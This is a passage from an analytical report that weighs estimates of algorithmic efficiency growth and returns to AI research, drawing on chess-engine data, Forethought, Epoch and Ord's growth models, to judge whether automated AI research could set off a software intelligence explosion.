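Scale dependence also makes g_A depend on the baseline. If a laboratory trains ever larger transformers with the same algorithm, in which only part of the network processes each word, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as compute grows. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The laboratory would therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress against LSTMs and none against ordinary transformers.

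Past residuals may therefore mislead about a software intelligence explosion, where compute stays fixed. Two simple formulas show why. Let T be training compute and C be capability, expressed as the compute that a baseline algorithm would need for the same performance. The usual assumption is:

C = A · T

An extreme form of scale dependence would instead be:

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, in suitable units. Suppose A and T both start at 1 and double every year. After three years both equal 8, and both formulas give C = 64. A researcher who removes the eightfold growth in compute finds an eightfold residual in either case. Now suppose compute stops at 8 while algorithms improve to 16. Under the usual assumption, capability doubles to 128. Under the extreme form it stays at 64, because the better algorithms have no larger training runs to exploit. The elasticity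 of capability with respect to efficiency, ε(C,A), is then zero, and the software feedback loop fails however high r is.

The truth probably lies between the two formulas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer already had an advantage of about 77 times over the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. The 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels refers to a slightly different version of the transformer, so the comparison is rough. Still, on a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the gain was available without further growth in compute. A change of architecture can therefore help a great deal at fixed compute. Holding compute fixed removes the additional benefit that old discoveries bring as training runs get larger, and that benefit is part of every historical estimate of g_A.

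The switch to transformers also makes the average a poor guide to any particular few years, because it contributes 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues account for, again on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues found faster progress after the start of 2017 than before, but only slight differences when they split their data at other years. They concluded that the evidence for a drastic speed-up was weak. If a few rare inventions produce most progress, an estimate from a single decade will overstate the normal pace if the decade includes one of them and understate it otherwise.

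### Better data

Developers have also learned to choose and clean their training text. In September 2026, Patel and Han argued in "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data" that this explains most of the recent improvement in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

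Ho and colleagues attribute 17% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, only 2% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and datasets. These older estimates cannot show whether the gain in data efficiency came from algorithms that learn more from the same text or from better text, because the equation behind them cannot distinguish the two.

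Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so better data cannot contribute to the gains they measured. They point to a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the team that ran it claims a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain would be about a tenth of the 22,000-fold total, and a tenfold gain nearly a quarter. Both are well short of the majority that Patel and Han attribute to data. Patel and Han may still be right about recent years, since the retraining experiments cover no innovations after 2023. Loss also depends on the text used for testing, which makes datasets harder to compare than architectures.

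For self-improvement, the kind of data matters as much as how much of the efficiency gain comes from data. A laboratory can gain only once from removing duplicated text from a web collection, and Tadepalli lists this among the easy improvements that AI research has already used up. Gains from text that human experts write require an outside input that doesn't grow just because AI improves. Data that AI systems select or write would stay inside the feedback loop, though producing it takes inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models.

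### Which kind of efficiency multiplies AI researchers

All of these estimates concern training efficiency. The number of AI systems a laboratory can run as researchers depends instead on inference efficiency, which is how little compute a trained model needs to do a given task. If inference efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work of the same quality. Capability is separate from both kinds of efficiency and determines which tasks AI can do.

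Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which is research output per unit of inference compute, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. The standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace any outstanding researcher, which he considers implausible. In his model, running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks that no copy can do. An acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly, because greater capability alone spreads a fixed amount of compute over more tasks.

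Gains in training efficiency also somewhat reduce the compute needed for inference. When a developer divides training compute well between model size and data, model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute, and the compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size. A threefold gain in training efficiency would then reduce the compute needed to run a model of unchanged quality by a factor of only about 1.7. If research effort grew only with the square root of A, the threshold for r would rise to 2.

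In practice, running costs appear to have fallen faster than this. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of running AI models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. To isolate technical progress, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps prices close to costs. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance, then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). On a mathematics benchmark, it fell by a factor of 3.3 a year.

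The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. For all 72 price records of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, rather than just the 35 from the leading models, the annual factor was 0.85, meaning that prices for a given score rose slightly, although the interval includes no change. The price study's explanation is that many developers optimise for other things, such as speed. A laboratory that wants as many AI researchers as possible would run the leading models, so the higher factor for those models is more relevant. But selecting only the leading models probably inflates that factor, because it discards many models that failed to improve on earlier ones. As in the training estimates, the residual includes better data. It also includes distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so some of the savings depend on a developer having trained the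 larger model first.

| Source | What became more efficient | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Training image classifiers to AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training language models, 231 models | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.4 (95% interval) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining experiments | Training language models at the compute of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 (if the exponent gap changes by a quarter) |
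| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Training models to a given time horizon | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 (95% interval) |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Training models to GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times | None given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price study | Running open-weight models on GPQA Diamond | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 (90% interval) |

The central estimates for language models are closer together than their ranges would suggest, but this is not strong evidence that they are right, because several of the papers share data and they measure different things. Even the differences between the central estimates matter for r. A gain of 3.5 times a year corresponds to a continuous growth rate 1.7 times as high as a gain of 2.1 times does, so r would also be 1.7 times as high for the same growth in research effort. Tadepalli finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order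 of magnitude across sources, more than estimates of any other input to his forecasts.

The figures in the table don't measure how quickly new capabilities arrive, and part of that progress comes from spending more on each task. Reasoning models, for example, generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. By one estimate, switching to them was worth as much as ten times more training compute, but they cost considerably more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found in their price data that scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant.

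The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance has fallen. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 copies of a model. If algorithms become 3.2 times as efficient over a year, the same chips could then run 3,200 copies of an equally capable model. If the laboratory switches to the newest model instead, and each task takes three times as much computation as before, the chips can run only about 330 copies, though these may be able to do research that the earlier model could not.

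## Growth in research effort and the resulting estimates of returns

By most estimates, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Whether this implies high or low returns to AI research depends on how fast research effort grew. If effort also tripled each year, r is 1. If effort only doubled, r is about 1.6, and if it grew fivefold, r is about 0.7. Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software, and most of their central values lie between 0.8 and 2, on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Much of the disagreement comes from how they count research effort.

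### Dividing one growth rate by the other

Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation turns it into a sum:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ·ln R − β·ln A

Over time, ln R rises at the rate g_R and ln A at the rate g_A. The growth rate of efficiency therefore changes, in proportional terms, at the rate

λ·g_R − β·g_A

On a balanced growth path this is zero, which again gives r = g_A/g_R.

Both growth rates have to be continuous, meaning the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. A threefold rise in a year is a rate of 1.10, and a tenfold rise is 2.30. Dividing the growth factors or the percentage increases gives the wrong answer when growth is this fast.

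Suppose research effort triples every year. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, r is 0.41/1.10, or about 0.37. If efficiency triples, r is 1. If it grows tenfold, r is 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include all three rates: 1.5 times for pretraining at small scale, about 3 times for pretraining in general, and 10 times in a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of training. So even if everyone agreed on the growth of research effort, the choice of efficiency estimate could determine whether the forecast is a slowdown, steady growth or an explosion.

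The ratio g_A/g_R equals r only on a balanced growth path. The true r is lower than the ratio if efficiency growth is slowing, because λ·g_R is then smaller than β·g_A, and higher if efficiency growth is speeding up. How much this matters depends on how quickly a field settles onto its balanced path. Near the path, the gap between g_A and its long-run value halves about every 0.7/(λ·g_R) years. For a laboratory that triples its effort every year, the gap halves in about one year if λ is 0.6 and three years if λ is 0.2. In a field where effort grows by 5% a year, halving the gap takes decades.

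A researcher who has measurements of efficiency and effort at many dates can instead fit the logarithmic equation directly. A linear regression of ln g_A on ln R and ln A estimates λ and β separately and doesn't require a balanced path. But if effort and efficiency rise together, as in the US data, the regression can recover little more than the ratio of λ to β, which the simple division already gives.

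### Adding up people and chips

Research effort has no natural unit, because it combines researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI systems doing research. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, with each input's share of research spending as its weight:

g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

Here L is the number of human researchers, E is experimental compute, K is inference compute used for research, and each S is a share of spending.

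Strictly, the weights should be elasticities, but spending shares can stand in for them if laboratories spend their money well. Suppose a laboratory spends $30 million on staff and $70 million on compute. If another million dollars would buy more research through staff than through compute, the laboratory should move money from compute to staff until the advantage disappears. After that, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research wherever it goes. Raising every input by 1% costs $1 million and, if doubling all inputs doubles research effort, adds 1% to effort. Raising staff alone by 1% costs $0.3 million, so it adds 0.3% to effort. The elasticity for staff is therefore 0.3, equal to the share of spending on staff.

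This reasoning assumes that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price, which they can't do during a chip shortage. An extra dollar of compute would then be worth more than an extra dollar of salary, and the elasticity of compute would exceed its share of spending. Since compute has tended to grow faster than staff, the weighted average would be too low and r too high.

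g_R can also be calculated as the growth rate of total research spending minus the growth rate of input prices. If spending triples in a year while the average price of inputs falls by 20%, the quantity of inputs rises 3.75 times. This method requires a suitable price index, which is hard to find for AI research. Bloom and colleagues could divide research spending by wages because most of it paid for people. AI laboratories also buy chips, and the price of computation falls quickly while wages don't, so dividing by wages alone would understate the growth in effort. Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing index that fits.

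### How fast the inputs have grown

Staff is the best-documented input. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that headcount grew by a factor of two to three a year, one for frontier laboratories in 2023–2025 and one for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022–2024. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate.

The stock of compute, measured as the number of chips adjusted for their power, has grown by about 3.3 times a year. Laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments. In 2024, final training runs for released models used an estimated 10% of OpenAI's research compute, and the rest went to runs that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of language models, show similar proportions. The compute used to train released models is therefore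 a poor measure of research effort, both because it is a small share of the total and because it has grown faster than the stock of chips.

With a weight of one third on staff and two thirds on compute, these figures imply that research effort grew by a factor of 2.8 to 3.2 a year, so a threefold rise is a sensible value for the worked example.

The inputs to this calculation are more uncertain than its narrow range suggests. Total headcount includes sales and legal staff, who may grow in number faster than researchers as a company starts to sell products. Some chips are used to serve customers, and if that share is growing, experimental compute has grown by less than 3.3 times a year. The one-third share is based on the cost of developing individual models, not on a laboratory's whole research budget.

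According to Cunningham and colleagues, no published figures exist for the compute laboratories use to run models for their own research. This hardly mattered a few years ago, but it might now that researchers use coding agents every day. If research inference makes up 20% of spending and grows tenfold each year while the other inputs triple, research effort grows by a factor of about 3.8. Threefold growth in efficiency then gives an r of 0.82 instead of 1. Leaving out AI labour makes human researchers look more productive than they are, and the error grows as AI does more of the work.

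### A chess engine with a long record

The software with the best data is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers have tracked its strength since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, into equivalent gains in computing time, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of speed. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes.

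Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole idea production function to 255 readings gave a much lower r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The fit used maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. It also allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish became much stronger in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

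The two answers differ because Stockfish was far from a balanced path. With the fitted values of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, growth of 23% a year in testing can support long-run efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, compared with the 55% observed. The rest of the observed growth was temporary, but with effort growing so slowly, the gap would take more than seven years to halve. Dividing the growth rates would therefore overstate returns, because it treats a long period of unusually fast progress as if it could be sustained.

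Unlike the data for the US economy, the Stockfish data contain some evidence that research effort affects progress. A test of λ = 0, which would mean effort has no effect, gave a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the readings and checked it against the rest, where it did slightly better than a model in which effort has no effect. But people may run more tests when progress looks promising, so progress may partly cause effort. The resulting bias could go in either direction, and they found no suitable outside cause of changes in testing that would let them correct for it.

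Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives chess more weight than other software because its data are better. It calls the result weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. The range within two standard errors of 0.83 is about 0.5 to 1.1, so r could still be above 1. Another advantage of the chess data is that they measure how much computing the finished program needs, the equivalent of inference efficiency for AI. But counting tests leaves out the work of the people who write the changes. If the developers' working hours grew by less than 23% a year, true effort grew more slowly than the number of tests, and r is probably higher than 0.83.

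### Estimates from a single growth rate

Most software has no record like Stockfish's. Often the only figure available is an average growth rate over a decade or two, which many combinations of λ and β could explain. For four such fields, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, starting with a deliberately wide range of possible values, called a prior, and giving more weight to the values that made the observed growth more likely. Under the prior, r had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5.

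Research effort in these fields was measured by the number of distinct authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the median estimate of r is 1.44, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. The Bayesian median is almost the same as the simple ratio, 1.45, because one growth rate carries little information beyond the ratio itself. The benefit of the Bayesian method is that it gives a range that reflects the uncertainty in r.

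The other medians are 1.58 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error; 1.08 for linear programming, a technique for optimising under constraints; and 3.54 for SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be true. Only the interval for SAT solvers, 1.3 to 6.9, lies entirely above 1, and it is based on very rough data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the growth rate from the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law and a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

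The high r for SAT solvers also reflects slow growth in research effort rather than fast progress. Efficiency doubled every two years, far more slowly than in vision, but the ratio implies that the number of SAT authors grew by only about 9% a year, while the number of vision authors nearly doubled annually. The vision count included only papers that OpenAlex also classified as deep learning, a field that was small in 2012. Counting all vision researchers would have shown slower growth in effort and a higher r.

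With so little data, the prior can also influence the result. Erdil and colleagues found that their method tends to infer diminishing returns from slow progress. This may be why the median for linear programming, where efficiency doubled only about every six years, is well below the simple ratio of 1.51.

Even a precise estimate of r for vision or reinforcement learning would not be a direct test of whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. The vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Neither dataset measures the compute needed to run a trained system, so r = 1 is not an exact threshold for them.

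### From image recognition to automated AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, starts from the vision estimate of 1.4 and adds a rough estimate for algorithms in general. A survey of many families of algorithms found a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, US programming jobs grew about 12-fold and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

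Forethought warns against relying on this figure, with good reason. Few programmers or computer science graduates do research on algorithms. The median is also sensitive to the choice of algorithm families. Close to half of them barely improved, and the median family sits just above that group, so a slightly different selection could have brought the growth rate, and therefore r, close to zero.

The same paper also considers gains that training efficiency leaves out. Improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, multiply the gains from better training algorithms and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double it again. The paper's best guess is therefore an r of 1 to 4. But researchers' stock of hardware was growing when they made past gains and may explain some of them, so Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for a period in which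 hardware stays constant.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, makes similar adjustments one at a time. It again starts with computer vision, and its final median estimate of returns is 1.2.

| Adjustment | Change | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | Starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
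| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall by 2030 as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The final estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for capability, which estimates how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be worth as much as the better AI that a laboratory could train after doubling its training efficiency. Small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The final estimate would be 0.6 without the adjustment, about 1.0 if 1.7 were used throughout the calculation, and 1.5 if 2.5 were used.

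In the notation of the acceleration condition, this factor is ε(R,C)·ε(C,A), which measures how strongly efficiency affects research effort through capability. The 1.2 is therefore closer to an estimate of the entire left-hand side, r·ε(R,C)·ε(C,A), than of r alone.

The factor of 9/16 comes from comparing two estimates for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown, who held performance fixed, estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while the later estimate was every nine months. Forethought attributes the difference to larger hardware, which let researchers find algorithms that work only at new scales. This is plausible and fits the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But the two estimates also cover different years and use different methods, so hardware may explain only part of the gap.

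Forethought's r also has a narrower meaning than λ/β. It measures the returns to cognitive labour alone, with compute for experiments held constant:

r_cog = λ·α/β

where α is the elasticity of research effort with respect to cognitive labour. The paper's median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. Those give an r_cog of 1.2, but λ/β is 2.4. In other words, doubling both labour and experimental compute would bring 2.4 doublings of software, and doubling labour alone would bring 1.2. A reader who compares 1.2 with a ratio based on all research inputs is comparing two different quantities.

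The range around the median, 0.4 to 3.6, is a judgement. It extends a factor of three in either direction and gives equal probability to equal proportional changes. Forethought uses this range in its simulations, and the paper's probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate follows from it. Neither the range nor the 60% represents a statistical confidence level.

### Language models and OpenAI's inputs

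In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models with two measures of research effort. They first repeated the Bayesian method, measuring effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all exceeded 1. Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90% interval that also lay above 1, but the intervals for the three fields were wide and overlapped considerably.

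Some of the underlying fits are implausible. Earlier work estimated λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Ho and Whitfill regard this as unrealistic but hope that the ratio λ/β can still be estimated from the data even when neither exponent can be estimated separately. But even the ratio is unreliable if the number of papers is a bad measure of effort.

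Paper counts are probably a bad measure of research effort on today's language models. They ignore the compute that laboratories use for experiments, as well as ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to research on computer vision. Adding every vision paper to the count would not solve the problem, because most have nothing to do with language models.

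So Ho and Whitfill also measured effort from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, or 2.3 times, and spending on compute at about 1.3, or 3.7 times. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which gives compute a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, adding their shares in the company and including a wider set of research costs raises it to about 75%. They took 67% as a central value and put efficiency growth at 1.1, or three times a year. The calculation is then:

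r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The estimate of r depends little on the uncertain compute share, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. It is 0.99 if the share is 59% and 0.93 if the share is 75%. The estimate depends far more on how fast efficiency grew. It would be 0.64 if efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, the figure from the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, and 2.0 if it grew tenfold. The method also assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak. Reasoning models may have sped up the growth.

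### Omitted compute and uncounted researchers

The estimate for OpenAI also depends heavily on which inputs are counted. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, which would imply an acceleration. Including compute lowers the result to 0.96, which would imply a slight slowdown. Leaving out compute overstates the returns because compute grew faster than staff.

Counting only one laboratory's inputs tends to have the opposite effect. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, and the number of academic researchers and their compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's staff and compute. Suppose research inside the laboratory triples every year, research outside it grows by 20%, and each has half the weight in producing useful ideas. Total effort then grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1.7, but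 counting only the laboratory's inputs would give an estimate of 1.

The proper weight for outside research is unknown. Ho and Whitfill point out that outside ideas may be much less useful if they don't work at the scale of frontier models. In that case, the laboratory's own inputs matter most, and the estimate needs little correction. A count of a single laboratory's staff combines both errors, which partly cancel, and nobody has the data to tell which is larger.

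Including compute properly raises a further problem for a software intelligence explosion. The r of 0.96 from OpenAI's inputs applies when staff and compute grow together. If only AI labour grows, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, r must be multiplied by labour's share of spending. With a labour share of one third, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall by a factor of three, which reduces the 0.96 to 0.32 and puts every estimate below 1. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 doesn't need this correction because it already allows for fixed compute.

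### Comparing the estimates

The published estimates for software, along with the ratio that follows from the OpenAI data, are these:

| Source | Software | Measure of research effort | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 (0.5 to 3.7) |
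| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, hardware growing | Mainly researchers | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, hardware fixed | Mainly researchers | 0.5 to 2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software, hardware fixed | Cognitive labour | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
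| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | Above 1 (90% interval also above 1) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision and reinforcement learning | Papers | Both above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 |

Most of these estimates are compatible with values close to 1, but they are not independent. Both of Forethought's papers rely heavily on the vision estimate from Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill analysed the same field with nearly the same method. The vision estimate depends on a single average growth rate and a database's classification of papers. If that growth rate were 30% too high, correcting it would lower most of the figures for AI software.

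Chess is the only case with frequent measurements of both effort and efficiency, and there the simple ratio was almost three times too high. The error may be smaller for AI, because research effort in AI has grown several times faster than Stockfish's testing. This should bring the field closer to its balanced path, provided λ isn't much lower for AI than for chess. But the growth rate of effort has changed as laboratories expanded, and nobody can check how close language models are to that path without a dated series of efficiency measurements.

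## What has to hold for past returns to predict automated research

Many estimates of r for software are above 1, so it is tempting to conclude that AI research will accelerate once AI systems do all of it. Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems expand the workforce that builds their successors. An r above 1 in past data suggests that the loop would be strong enough to accelerate, but only if five premises hold:

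1. Growth was balanced over the sample, so the ratio of the growth rates equals r.
2. The elasticities λ and β stay constant far outside the range of the data.
3. The efficiency that researchers measured is the efficiency that multiplies AI researchers.
4. AI labour enters research as human labour did, so enough weaker researchers can replace a better one.
5. A sudden jump in parallel effort has the same effect as decades of gradual growth.

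If efficiency grew faster than research effort and all five premises hold, automated research will accelerate. This conclusion also assumes that laboratories have enough compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this compute as a separate input that could limit progress.

### Balanced growth and the separation of λ from β

The best objection to assuming balanced growth comes from the chess engine Stockfish, for which the ratio of growth rates was almost three times the fitted r. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio of average growth rates approaches r if effort rises steadily and λ is large.

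One reply is to fit the whole idea production function, which doesn't require balanced growth. But this means estimating λ and β separately, and steady growth provides almost no information about their separate values. Suppose research effort and efficiency both triple every year. If λ and β are both 1, the extra effort triples the growth rate of efficiency each year and the extra difficulty cuts it to a third, so it stays constant. If both are 0.2, the extra effort raises the growth rate by about 25% and the extra difficulty cancels that increase, so both pairs of values fit the data equally well.

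Real series are not perfectly smooth, but they can come close. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of effort and efficiency, Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that n observations carry as much information for separating the exponents as

n · (1 − ρ²)

observations of uncorrelated series. If a laboratory had five years of monthly readings with a correlation of 0.99, its 60 observations would be worth little more than one. Measuring more often wouldn't help much, because the extra readings would lie along the same trend. The laboratory would need periods in which effort departed from the trend.

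Simultaneity can also bias estimates of λ, because research effort may raise efficiency, but success also attracts researchers and money. Suppose a lucky breakthrough doubles the growth rate of efficiency, and laboratories respond by expanding their research effort by 50% in the same year. Anyone who attributes the faster growth since the previous year to the extra effort will estimate λ at 1.7, even if that effort achieved nothing. If a company instead hires more people whenever it falls behind schedule, high effort will coincide with slow progress, and the estimate of λ will be too low.

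The ratio of growth rates is more robust. If the idea production function is correct and growth is balanced, λ·g_R equals β·g_A regardless of why research effort grew, so the ratio still gives r. But it can't show that effort matters. If a field's software became 40% more efficient every year thanks to ideas borrowed from mathematics, and its success attracted 18% more researchers a year, the ratio would be about 2 even though the extra researchers contributed nothing.

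AI research is unlikely to be like this imaginary field, and the Stockfish data give some evidence that effort matters. Balanced growth is therefore a reasonable approximation for a field whose effort has grown quickly and steadily, provided λ isn't very small. The approximation gives r but not λ or β, and their values matter a great deal if effort suddenly jumps.

### Which equations produce an explosion

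A laboratory that automated its research would soon leave the range in which anyone has observed λ and β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how far the usual predictions depend on the assumption that such exponents stay constant. He starts from a more general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f can be any positive function, and A can measure either efficiency or capability. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

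t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite by a definite date, which Ord calls singular growth. Otherwise, A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows.

With constant elasticities and fully automated research, f(A) is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). If r is above 1, the exponent is also above 1 and the integral is always finite. If the starting level and the constant of proportionality are both 1, A reaches infinity in 1 unit of time when the exponent is 2 and in 10 units when it is 1.1. In this family of equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

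For other functions, the proportional growth rate can rise without limit even though the integral is infinite. For example, if f(A) = A·ln(A), the growth rate is ln(A), so the logarithm of efficiency grows exponentially. Raising ln(A) to any power above 1 makes the integral finite.

| dA/dt proportional to | Growth of A over time | Infinite by a definite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | No |
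| A · ln(A) | Doubly exponential | No |
| A · ln(A) · ln(ln(A)) | Triply exponential | No |
| A · ln(A)^1.1 | Singular | Yes |
| A^1.1 | Singular (hyperbolic) | Yes |

These functions would be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the annual growth rate of efficiency is exactly ln(A), and researchers observe it while A rises from 10 to 1,000. The growth rate triples, from 2.3 to 6.9. A power law with an exponent of 0.24 also triples over this range and never differs from the logarithm by more than about 16%, which is well within the error of existing measurements. But if growth continues from A = 1,000, A reaches infinity after about seven months under the power law and only 320,000 in the same time under the logarithm.

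Ord finds the logarithmic form plausible if A represents the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their total number, for example because they learn a little from one another. He notes that this case is narrow, since duplication or rising difficulty could easily push growth below it. Small fluctuations in f usually don't change the outcome, provided f stays positive. The outcome depends on how f behaves over the whole range, most of which lies outside any sample.

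### The time each round takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He shows that when improvement comes in rounds, growth is singular only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets this condition. If AI researchers took over the development of faster computers, each doubling of computing speed would halve the time needed for the next. A first doubling of two years, followed by doublings of one year, six months and so on, would bring infinite speed after four years. But the doublings have to shorten quickly enough. If they took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length would have no limit, and speed would never become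 infinite.

If every round takes at least a month, a year contains at most twelve rounds. Each adds a finite amount, so singular growth is impossible whatever the value of r. Ord thinks a minimum round length is very likely. An AI system can redesign its scaffold (the program that surrounds a model and manages its work) in seconds, but those gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same, and better pretraining takes months.

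Progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time. If A starts at 2 and each generation adds A² to it, A rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in four generations. If each generation instead multiplies A by a constant factor, growth is faster than exponential while generations are getting shorter and settles into a much faster exponential once they reach the minimum length.

Supporters of the standard model can accept most of this, because few if any of them expect infinite progress. They only need λ and β to stay roughly constant long enough to produce a large acceleration, and Ord agrees that a hyperbola could fit a long stretch of AI progress before failing. This weaker premise is reasonable, but past data can't show how long the stretch would last. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1, measured over a limited range, as some evidence for an explosion but not confirmation.

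### Physical limits on efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency must have a limit, because any useful computation takes some minimum number of operations. If an AI system uses 10^15 operations for a task and no program could do it with fewer than 10^9, efficiency at that task can rise at most a millionfold, or about 20 doublings.

The standard idea production function has no such ceiling, because with a constant β improvements never run out. A ceiling K can be added by multiplying the growth rate by a term that falls to zero as A approaches it:

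g_A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β) · (1 − A/K)

When A is a thousandth of K, the last term is 0.999, so past data would show no sign of the limit. But acceleration ends well before efficiency reaches that limit. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the growth rate peaks when A is a third of K. With β = 0.9, it peaks at 9% of K, because the limit offsets a weaker acceleration sooner.

Ord adds that a system might stall below the physical limit, for instance by becoming too large or complex to improve. Both kinds of ceiling are consistent with the prediction that automated research will accelerate at first. The acceleration could be very large if today's algorithms are many doublings below the ceiling, but it may hardly begin if they are close to it.

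### Whether the measured efficiency multiplies AI researchers

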